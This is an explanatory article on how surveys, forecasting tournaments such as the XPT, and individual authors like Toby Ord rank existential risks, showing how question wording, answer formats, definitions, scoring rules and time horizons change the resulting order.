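# How Expert Panels Rank Existential Risks, and Why the Order Depends on Assumptions

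## What it means to rank existential risks

A ranking of existential risks lists threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, from most to least likely. The usual entries are artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroids. Researchers mostly ask people who study the threats for probabilities and sort the answers, though for a few threats they can calculate an estimate from past events.

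One early attempt to rank existential risks dates from 2008. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* ended a three-year effort with a list of health threats. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) describes the effort, and *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that two of the threats have "extinction potential". The lists disagree, sometimes because the people behind them hold different views about the world, and sometimes only because they settled a question of definition or arithmetic differently. It is hard to tell which from the finished list.

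### Existential risk, extinction and global catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans are left, but existential risks include more than extinction. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) restates it as a threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shortens this in his book *The Precipice* (2020) to a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He counts three ways this could happen: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. A tyranny that lasts for ever is therefore an existential catastrophe even if billions of people are alive under it. If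 a war kills most of humanity but the survivors eventually rebuild, it is not an existential catastrophe.

What counts as an existential risk depends partly on the meaning of "desirable". ÓhÉigeartaigh cites critics who argue that most people alive would not share Bostrom's picture of a good future. Forecasters who disagree about what humanity's potential consists of are answering slightly different questions, even if they read the same words.

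A global catastrophe is a disaster far short of extinction, but the term has no agreed threshold. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the death of 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today. The XPT also used 10%, but required the deaths to occur within five years. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the other two.

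Researchers also sort threats by origin. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in *BMJ Global Health*, separates exogenous risks (supervolcanoes, asteroids, exploding stars) from endogenous risks, which arise from human activity (nuclear war, pandemics, rapid climate change, advanced AI). Even natural pandemics usually count as endogenous, because human contact spreads them. The split matters for ranking because exogenous threats have left traces in rock and on the surface of the moon, while the newest human-made threats have left none.

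In most fields, a risk is a probability multiplied by a magnitude. Rankings of existential risks usually leave out the magnitude. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) explain that probability is enough if every threat on the list has the same severity, human extinction. If one threat would cause extinction and another the collapse of civilisation, ranking them by probability alone ignores the difference in severity.

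### Probability without a track record

In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, the data scientist Steven Stern (2023) starts with a die to explain what such a probability could mean. Over many rolls, a three comes up about one time in six, so the probability is a frequency. A weather forecaster's "1 in 6 chance of rain tomorrow" is less direct because tomorrow happens only once, but anyone can collect all the days on which she gave that figure and count how many were wet. No such count is possible for extinction, because it can happen at most once and nobody would be left to check the forecast.

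Asteroids are a partial exception because there is a record of past impacts. From the record on the moon, Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that an asteroid big enough to cause extinction has about a 1 in 300 million chance of striking Earth within a hundred years. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet is 1 in 1 million, which is 300 times as high. The estimates differ partly because craters can be used to estimate how often impacts happen, but not how many people would survive one. Salotti thinks some populations would survive an asteroid like the one that ended the dinosaurs, while Ord thinks survival is possible but the risk of extinction is high.

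For AI or an engineered virus there is no count at all, and the probability is a degree of belief: how strongly a person expects the event, given what she knows. On this view, which takes its name from the statistician Thomas Bayes, she begins with an initial estimate, the prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (how probable the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how probable it is if the claim is false)

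Suppose one person gives a threat a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and both then see evidence that is twice as probable if the threat is real as if it is not. The first person's odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%, and the second person's estimate rises to about 0.2%. Both reasoned correctly, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about ninety. Enough evidence would make them converge, but there is very little evidence about extinction, which is why Beard and colleagues call these starting estimates, or priors, disproportionately important in this field. They add that a degree of belief is not arbitrary, because whoever states one owes reasons that others can challenge.

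Stern suggests treating Ord's figures as relative ranks, because nobody can show that they are calibrated. Statisticians call estimates calibrated if, for example, events given a 1 in 6 chance happen one time in six. Ranks need only discrimination, which means that likelier events get higher numbers. Stern's caution is sensible, but the order is supported by no more outcomes than the numbers are. Ranks also omit the size of the differences. Someone who gives one threat a 1 in 10 chance and another 1 in 1,000 believes the first is a hundred times likelier.

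### From question to list

The probabilities come from expert elicitation, superforecasters and models. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, such as elections. Organisers ask them about longer-range ones. Models are used to calculate the probability of something nobody has seen from things that people can observe or at least estimate. Beard and colleagues, who collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, describe models that extrapolate from the record of small disasters to enormous ones, and others that multiply the probabilities of the steps in a chain of events.

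Ord explains some of his own figures by multiplying probabilities in this way, and each probability is his own judgement. In an interview that Aird (2020) quotes in a public database of such estimates, he gave a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential, which multiply to 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. For AI, he gave a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future, which multiply to 10%.

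To rank existential risks, somebody chooses the threats, specifies the outcome and the date, asks a panel or runs a model, combines the answers for each threat into one figure, and sorts the figures. Each step involves a choice, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) shows most of them. It reports the results of an informal questionnaire that asked participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 for their best guesses about disasters before 2100.

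The questionnaire named eight threats and let respondents add their own. Several added totalitarian world government, climate disasters and resource shortages, and others mentioned asteroids and physics experiments. The results don't rank these additions because no question asked respondents to estimate them. The eight named threats also overlap, since "all wars" includes "all nuclear wars". Some questions asked for total deaths, while the pandemic questions asked only about the single biggest outbreak, so several pandemics would count for less than several wars.

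The order also depends on the outcome being considered. Respondents gave separate probabilities for at least 1 million dead, at least 1 billion dead, and extinction. For at least 1 million dead, a natural pandemic ranks second of the eight threats, with a median of 60%, and superintelligent AI ranks seventh, with 10%. For extinction, the natural pandemic ranks seventh, with 0.05%, and AI is joint first. The same people gave all these estimates on the same form. A rank reversal occurs when two threats change places like this because an assumption changed, with no new evidence about either.

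Forecasters also choose an end date and what to assume people will do before then. Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6 allows for humanity starting to take these risks seriously. He has said his estimate would be about 1 in 3 if the world mostly kept ignoring them.

Sandberg and Bostrom combined the answers by taking the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. They left out blanks, but they warn that some blanks may have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion". If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and two left the question blank, the median would be 5%, but it would drop to 2% if the blanks counted as zeros. If more people skipped the question on nanotechnology than the one on war, counting blanks as zeros could change the order of the risks as well as the numbers.

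Even sorting the risks by estimate can require a choice. Nanotechnology weapons and AI tied for the highest at 5%, and Sandberg and Bostrom listed nanotechnology first.

### Two early lists

Ord's table in *The Precipice* came twelve years later and gives one author's personal estimates, made after about a decade of work on the subject. Neither list comes from a structured elicitation or from superforecasters, and only a few of Ord's rows rest on a model. The two lists are still the natural place to start because each covers a broad set of threats. Ord's figures here follow Aird's transcription.

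| Sandberg and Bostrom: human extinction before 2100, median answer | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120, personal estimate |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons: 5% | Unaligned AI: 1 in 10 |
| Superintelligent AI: 5% | Engineered pandemics: 1 in 30 |
| All wars, including civil wars: 4% | Unforeseen human-caused risks: 1 in 30 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic: 2% | Other human-caused risks: 1 in 50 |
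| All nuclear wars: 1% | Nuclear war: 1 in 1,000 |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident: 0.5% | Climate change: 1 in 1,000 |
| Biggest natural pandemic: 0.05% | Other environmental damage: 1 in 1,000 |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism: 0.03% | Naturally arising pandemics: 1 in 10,000 |
| | Supervolcanic eruption: 1 in 10,000 |
| | Asteroid or comet impact: 1 in 1,000,000 |
| | Stellar explosion: 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
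| **Overall: 19%** | **Overall: 1 in 6 (about 17%)** |

The overall figures nearly match, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, and in both lists most of the total comes from new or future technology. But the match is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Aird warns that people who make these estimates have often seen one another's numbers, and the institute that published the survey also employed Ord.

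The lists differ further down. Ord's estimates cover a slightly longer period and more outcomes, since extinction is only one of his three kinds of existential catastrophe. If he had agreed with the 2008 respondents about every threat, all his estimates should be at least as high as theirs. His estimate for AI is double theirs, and the wider definition might explain some or all of the difference. His estimate for nuclear war is a tenth of theirs, which a wider definition can't explain, so he thought nuclear war was less likely to cause human extinction than they did.

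Molecular nanotechnology fell furthest. Ord grouped it under "other" human-caused risks, with dystopian scenarios, contamination by microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, and gave the whole group 1 in 50 (2%). Unless he counted some of the danger under another heading, nanotechnology went from 5% to only part of that 2%. Engineered pandemics took joint second place with unforeseen risks, at 1 in 30 each.

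Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), could not tell whether Ord's "unaligned AI" category covers only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes, or also systems that obey a malicious owner. If Ord meant only the first kind, the total risk from AI could be higher than 1 in 10.

### What a rank leaves out

A ranking without probabilities shows the order of the risks but not how far apart they are. In the 2008 survey, AI ranks one place above war, with a probability of 5% compared with 4%. In Ord's table, asteroids also rank one place above exploding stars, but their probability is a thousand times higher.

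Ord wrote that his estimates are there to show "the right order of magnitude", and he added in the caption to the table that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird found even that surprisingly confident for such a subject. Within Ord's range, the risk from AI could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics from about 1% to 10%. The ranges for the top four rows overlap enough that those rows could fall in any order. Nuclear war, though, reaches 0.3% at most, and the lowest of the top four, the "other" human-caused risks, goes no lower than about 0.7%. On Ord's own error bars, the table supports the claim that each of the top four is a bigger danger than nuclear war, but gives little support for any particular order among them.

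Two people who agree on the order of the risks can also differ greatly on how far apart they are. In a reply to Ord, also in 2020, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 0.05% and the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Both men rank AI above engineered pandemics, but Ord's figure for AI is three times his figure for pandemics, while Fodor's is 250 times. Fodor's figure for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's, and his figure for pandemics is more than 15,000 times lower. The comparison is rough, because Fodor considered only one route to disaster from AI and asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously. Even so, a government that believed Ord would have reason to spend heavily against engineered viruses, while one that believed Fodor might see little reason to do so on grounds of extinction alone.

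## How panels are asked for probabilities, and how the wording moves the answers

The simplest way to collect probabilities is to give everyone the same form once, as in the 2008 questionnaire in Oxford. A one-off survey is cheap, and busy experts will usually agree to take it. But respondents don't find out if they misread a question, or if another participant knows something they don't.

A forecasting question can fix a date and ask for the probability that something will have happened by then, or fix a probability and ask for the date. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public on a different subject, gave some respondents the first version and others the second. Rankings of existential risks nearly always fix the date. In the survey's fixed-date version, respondents chose a number between 0% and 100%, with a note on what 0%, 50% and 100% meant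 and the remark that anything under 50% was "more likely not to occur". This guidance is sensible for an event that might well happen, but it is little use to someone deciding between 1% and 1 in 100,000, and many of the threats on a list of existential risks fall in that range.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a series of surveys with feedback in between. A facilitator sends out the questions, and the experts answer separately and anonymously. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, along with the reasons people gave for unusual ones. Everyone answers again, either changing their number or keeping it, and the rounds continue until the answers stop moving much. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one, and nobody has to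 defend a first guess in public. The drawback is that people may drift towards the middle just because they have seen where it is, so a panel can converge without anyone learning anything.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne later developed the IDEA protocol, which is named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first looks into the question alone and writes down a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order, so that she thinks about the extremes before settling on a number. The facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts compare their reasons and check that they have read the question the same way. Each expert then gives a second estimate in private. The experts don't have to agree, and the facilitator combines their second estimates, usually by averaging them.

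The discussion can change a ranking even if it turns up no new facts about the threats. Suppose five experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%, which averages about 2.3%. Then it comes out that the fifth expert was thinking of any large nuclear war, whether or not it killed everyone, and she changes her answer to 0.5%. The average falls to 0.44%. If the panel's average for engineered pandemics was 1% throughout, nuclear war ranks above pandemics before the discussion and below them after it. (The median for nuclear war is 0.5% both times.)

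### The design of the XPT

The XPT also had private estimates, discussion and revision, but it ran for four months, from June to October 2022, and offered prizes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a hybrid of a forecasting tournament and a persuasion tournament. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who helped run it, explained the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters, wanted to compare many people's answers to identical questions. The estimates they had found were mostly scattered, and definitions of an AI disaster ranged from mild annoyance to human extinction. The team spent about six months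 on definitions, and Karger says the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe was three pages long.

To find experts, the organisers wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks that work on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological risks, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third analyst stepped in where the first two disagreed. The organisers took more experts on AI than on climate change because more of the questions were about AI. Karger calls the result "a convenience sample". The experts were willing to spend four months on a forecasting project, and they may not think like those who weren't.

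The institute has published inconsistent counts of the superforecasters among the 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while elsewhere the institute gives 89 superforecasters. The difference is too small to matter for the overall medians, but the size of the specialist groups matters more. Karger recalls only about ten nuclear experts, and in a group that small, one or two people can shift the median.

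Everyone had to estimate the main existential and catastrophic risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024, and could answer more if they liked. The forecasting went through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts.
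3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update once more.

Participants gave reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash.

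Karger said some of the arguments were excellent and some "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing". An expert might say she had based her forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster would answer that this was just one philosopher's opinion. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting, often for more than a week, for replies from a team of mostly anonymous usernames. Another wished for calls instead of comment threads. A reader in the same comments quoted dropout rates of 19% for the superforecasters and 51% for the experts.

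Over the months of discussion, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the first, private stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. A one-off survey of the same experts would therefore have reported 6% rather than 3%. AI remained the highest-ranked single threat. Karger is wary of attributing the changes to persuasion, since news during those months may have reassured people, and the dropouts make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. He saw little change on most other questions. Because of what he learned from these results, the institute went back to surveying experts for a later study of nuclear risk, asking about 100 of them without months of online debate.

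### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For the shorter-run questions, the organisers set money aside and promised the most accurate forecasters bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score if she states the probability she believes. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

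This rule barely penalizes errors about rare events. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. Her estimate is ten times too high, but her average extra penalty is only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. If she says 60% for an event with a true probability of 50%, the extra penalty is 0.01, more than a hundred times as large. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has more reason to work on questions with probabilities near 50% than on rare disasters.

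*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but no better than a coin flip on the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-chance questions, gets a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.1.

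A logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, is harsher at the extremes than the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty for saying 1% when the true probability is 0.1% is about a third of the penalty for saying 60% when it is 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that anyone who uses the quadratic rule treats 0.01 and 0.001 as nearly the same probability, while the logarithmic rule treats them as far apart. This makes the logarithmic rule more useful for ranking threats whose probabilities mostly fall below 1%.

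Neither rule can do much to motivate careful forecasts for 2100. Few people will work harder for ten dollars that arrive in 78 years, and nobody can be paid after an extinction. The XPT's organisers therefore turned to reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version, in which organisers randomly split good forecasters into two teams and each team tries to predict the median of the other's answers.

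Suppose the five members of Team B put the chance of extinction from an engineered virus at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 4%, so their median is 0.5%. On Team A, Ana predicts a median of 0.6% and Ben predicts 3%. Ana earns more because she missed by 0.1 percentage points and Ben missed by 2.5. Both find out the next day.

This gives Ana a reason to answer honestly because she hasn't seen Team B's answers. She knows only that they forecast about as well as she does and are reading the same evidence. If she thinks the evidence points to 0.6%, she should expect them to end up near 0.6% too, so her best prediction of their answer is also her best estimate of the risk.

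The argument fails if both teams settle on an obvious round number such as 1%, because they then predict each other perfectly and the organisers learn nothing. Karger and colleagues accept this in their 2022 proposal, and say that the ground rules have to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. It also matters whose answers people have to predict. In the interview, Karger gives the example of predicting the answer of a stranger in New York. If the topic is complicated, you might do best by guessing that the stranger will say 50%. Even under better rules, if Ana knows about a laboratory accident that Team B has never heard of, she earns more by leaving it out of her answer.

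There is some evidence that the method works on questions whose answers can be checked. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives. Karger describes three groups of about 500 members of the public, all answering short-run questions. One group simply said what they thought, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, adds that the reciprocal group was slightly but not significantly less accurate than the group paid for accuracy, and that the two groups spent similar amounts of time on the questions and consulted similar numbers of sources. This supports using the method for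 elections or prices, but the experiment could not test whether predicting superforecasters also makes people more accurate about events with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

For each long-run question about existential risk in the XPT, participants gave their own belief and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say. Only these predictions earned rewards. The published headline figures are mainly participants' own beliefs, so the XPT ranking that people usually quote comes from answers that weren't rewarded for accuracy.

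According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may be because better forecasters see less danger. It may also be because people often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own view is near the middle will predict the middle well without having better judgment. Karger and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, which would fit either explanation.

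### The same question in percentages and in odds

The organisers also surveyed the public, whose answers depended heavily on the wording. They recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to give the probability of several disasters by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer for human extinction was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Karger at first thought he could have just surveyed random people online from the start.

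His team then surveyed the same sample again with a different form. People first saw ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Reduction |
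|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Nobody had learned anything about AI or viruses in between. Karger thinks many people who write a low number don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. In his telling, she said she had to be an optimist, and then gave about 15%.

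The second form changed at least two things, the format and the examples. Respondents were also answering for a second time, which may have suggested that something was wrong with their first answer. In the comments on the institute's announcement, readers disagreed about which of these mattered most. One expected the odds format to be enough on its own to change the answers, because people mostly hear percentages used for things like elections and "1 in a million" used for things like lotteries. Another suspected the examples and suggested a cleaner experiment, in which one group would see the rare events written as percentages and another would see the "1 in X" form with only common events, such as the roll of a die.

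Studies of other risks suggest that format alone has a smaller effect. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people who read the same risk in different formats found "1 in x" the most alarming, with perceived risk about 30 percentage points higher than for a plain percentage. The same effect could lower estimates when people write the numbers themselves, as the XPT participants did. If 1 in 1,000 feels more dangerous than 0.1%, a person who wants to say "hardly any danger" will need a smaller probability in the "1 in X" form. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, found that asking people how often an avalanche would happen per hundred slopes or days sometimes gave lower averages than asking for a percentage. Neither study found anything close to a 600,000-fold change, so the examples probably caused much of the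 difference in the XPT survey.

A follow-up by Karger's team supports the same conclusion. When they cut the rarest events from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number left. Perhaps these people can't handle small probabilities, or perhaps they only meant that the risk is negligible and chose the closest available number. In the original version, the median for extinction, 1 in 15 million, was close to the 1 in 10 million given for a newborn becoming president. It would be a mistake to read either that median or the 5% as a considered estimate.

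### Would experts move as much?

By the time of the 2024 interview, the second form had gone only to the public. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, guessed that it would affect superforecasters and experts less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking in both percentages and odds. A reader replied that the new wording could cut the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. Both changes would be smaller than the public's, but the published figures would still be nearly worthless as absolute numbers.

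In the XPT, both groups answered in percentages and put extinction from causes outside human control at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. They were evidently willing to give small numbers when they thought those were right, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI can't just be the lowest figure that occurred to them. It might still fall if someone showed them a list of lightning deaths first. The staff member is probably right about the direction of the effect, but only an experiment can settle its size, as the reader says.

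### Better ways to ask about very small probabilities

In a plan for further research, Morris and the institute describe two opposite errors. People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but once asked to think about one, they give it too much weight. This is a problem for any ranking, because asking about a threat can inflate its estimated probability. A threat with its own question may rank above an equally likely one that the organisers left in a category called "other".

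One remedy is to ask for comparisons. Participants get a known risk, such as death by lightning, and say whether the threat is more or less likely. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asking her the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below 1 in a million. He told her that lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, reasoning that stings probably kill more people than lightning. He said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low and her second was close. The reference point raised her estimate, so examples don't always lower people's estimates.

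But bee stings and lightning are similar sorts of accident, and most people have some idea which is more common. Extinction from AI has no similar event to compare it with. Karger suggests working up to it gradually, for instance by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. That risk has a base rate, but technology might change it.

Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher, was leading a large experiment on these methods when Karger gave the interview. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers about rare events, though Karger did not know whether the finding would hold up. Morris and the institute also want to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. Their 2022 proposal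 recommended simulations as training, so that people could practise on probabilities below 1% before answering questions about extinction.

Another possibility is to change the scale. *The Improbability Scale* proposes this formula, where p is the probability of the event:

improbability = −log₁₀(p)

An event that is sure to happen scores 0, a 1 in 10 chance scores 1, a 1 in 100 chance scores 2, and so on. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, and a supernova close enough to Earth to harm living things scores 8.8. On this scale the public's two medians for extinction are 1.3 and 7.2. A panel that answered in whole numbers would at least have to decide whether a threat was nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, both of which become 0 when rounded to the nearest percent. However, a 1 in 50 threat and a 1 in 200 threat would both score 2.

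Morris and the institute mention a blunter proposal from some advocates of the precautionary principle, for use if none of these methods works. If forecasters can't tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, the advocates say, governments should treat the lower probability as if it were the higher one. That may be prudent for a single technology, but in a ranking it would put all the very unlikely threats in a tie.

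### When wording changes the order

If a new wording divides every threat's probability by the same number, the order of the threats and the ratios between them stay the same, so someone who cares only about ranks could ignore the wording. The survey of the public gives some support for such a uniform change, because the median probabilities of extinction from AI and from any cause fell by similar factors. But this is a weak test because extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI, so no consistent person could have ranked AI higher. A better test would compare two separate threats.

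The table below shows one imaginary forecaster's beliefs and what could happen to them.

| Threat | What she believes | To the nearest percent | Everything divided by 10,000 | An uneven effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 2% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.6% | 1% | 0.00006% | 0.00006% |
| Nuclear war | 0.4% | 0% | 0.00004% | 0.004% |
| Asteroid | 0.0001% | 0% | 0.00000001% | 0.0001% |

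Rounding to the nearest percent puts nuclear war and asteroids both at zero, although she thinks war is 4,000 times likelier. Pandemics stay above zero, so war looks impossible by comparison. If she refused to write anything below 1%, the last three threats would all tie. Real panels face the same problem. The XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war and natural causes were all under half a percent, so a form that accepted only whole percentages would have recorded all three as zero. The Scottish avalanche study used a slider with whole numbers, which may have made low answers harder to give, according to its report.

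In the last column the wording divides AI and pandemics by 10,000, nuclear war by only 100, and asteroids not at all. Nuclear war is now first, and asteroids have overtaken pandemics. In general, if threat A starts out ahead of threat B, they change places when

(reduction in A ÷ reduction in B) > (old probability of A ÷ old probability of B)

If two threats have similar estimates to begin with, a small difference in how much each is reduced can close the gap between them. In the survey of the public, the estimates fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, a ratio of 1.25. The 2008 respondents gave AI 5% and war 4%, also a ratio of 1.25. If a change of wording had divided their AI estimate by 750,000 and their war estimate by 600,000, both would have been 1 in 15 million.

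The answer format is likely to affect estimates for some risks more than others. Someone who knows how often large asteroids strike can give the same answer as a percentage or as odds. For AI, she has only a feeling that the risk is small, so the number she gives may depend on the format. Ord puts the risk of an asteroid or comet catastrophe at 1 in 1 million. The public's 2% estimate makes extinction from AI 20,000 times more likely than that, while the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million makes it 30 times less likely. If Salotti's asteroid estimate of 1 in 300 million is used instead, AI ranks higher in both formats, though it is only ten times more likely when the public answers in odds.

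## How definitions, threat categories and time horizons change the order

In the 2008 survey, the order of the threats changed with the number of deaths. The XPT allows a closer look, because the same superforecasters answered for two levels of severity and three dates. Besides its 10% threshold for a catastrophe, the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The medians below come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's separate post on nuclear risk gives the same nuclear figures.

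| Threat | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
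| Other natural causes | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause (a separate question) | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

Nuclear weapons rank above AI as a cause of catastrophe at every date. They also rank first for extinction by 2030, when AI ranks below natural causes other than pathogens, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. AI ranks first for extinction by 2050 and by 2100. Combining the two kinds of pathogen puts biological risk third on both lists for 2100, at 1.8% for catastrophe and about 0.012% for extinction.

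The biological figures are less comparable than the rest. The tournament's funders worried that discussing pathogens might spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about them only in a one-off survey afterwards, which some participants skipped. The 78 superforecasters who answered the survey's AI questions had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100 in the tournament, compared with 0.38% for all the superforecasters. They may therefore have been slightly less worried about risks in general.

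### How many people have to die

Nearly any route to extinction passes through a catastrophe, so roughly:

chance of extinction = chance of a catastrophe × chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction

Dividing one median by the other gives an idea of the last term. For nuclear weapons it is 0.074 ÷ 4, or about 1 in 54. For AI it is 0.38 ÷ 2.13, or between 1 in 5 and 1 in 6. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but their medians make the AI catastrophe nearly ten times as likely to finish everyone off. That is how AI ends up five times ahead for extinction. (A ratio of medians need not match any one person's beliefs, but the gap is wide.)

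The teams' written arguments help explain this. A large enough attack on cities, or a severe nuclear winter, could kill 800 million people, but killing almost everyone is much harder. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would target the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. That leaves nuclear winter as the way a war could kill almost everyone. Some teams thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global war would.

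Five thousand survivors is also a very small number, since a war that killed 99% of humanity would still leave 80 million people. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people survive.

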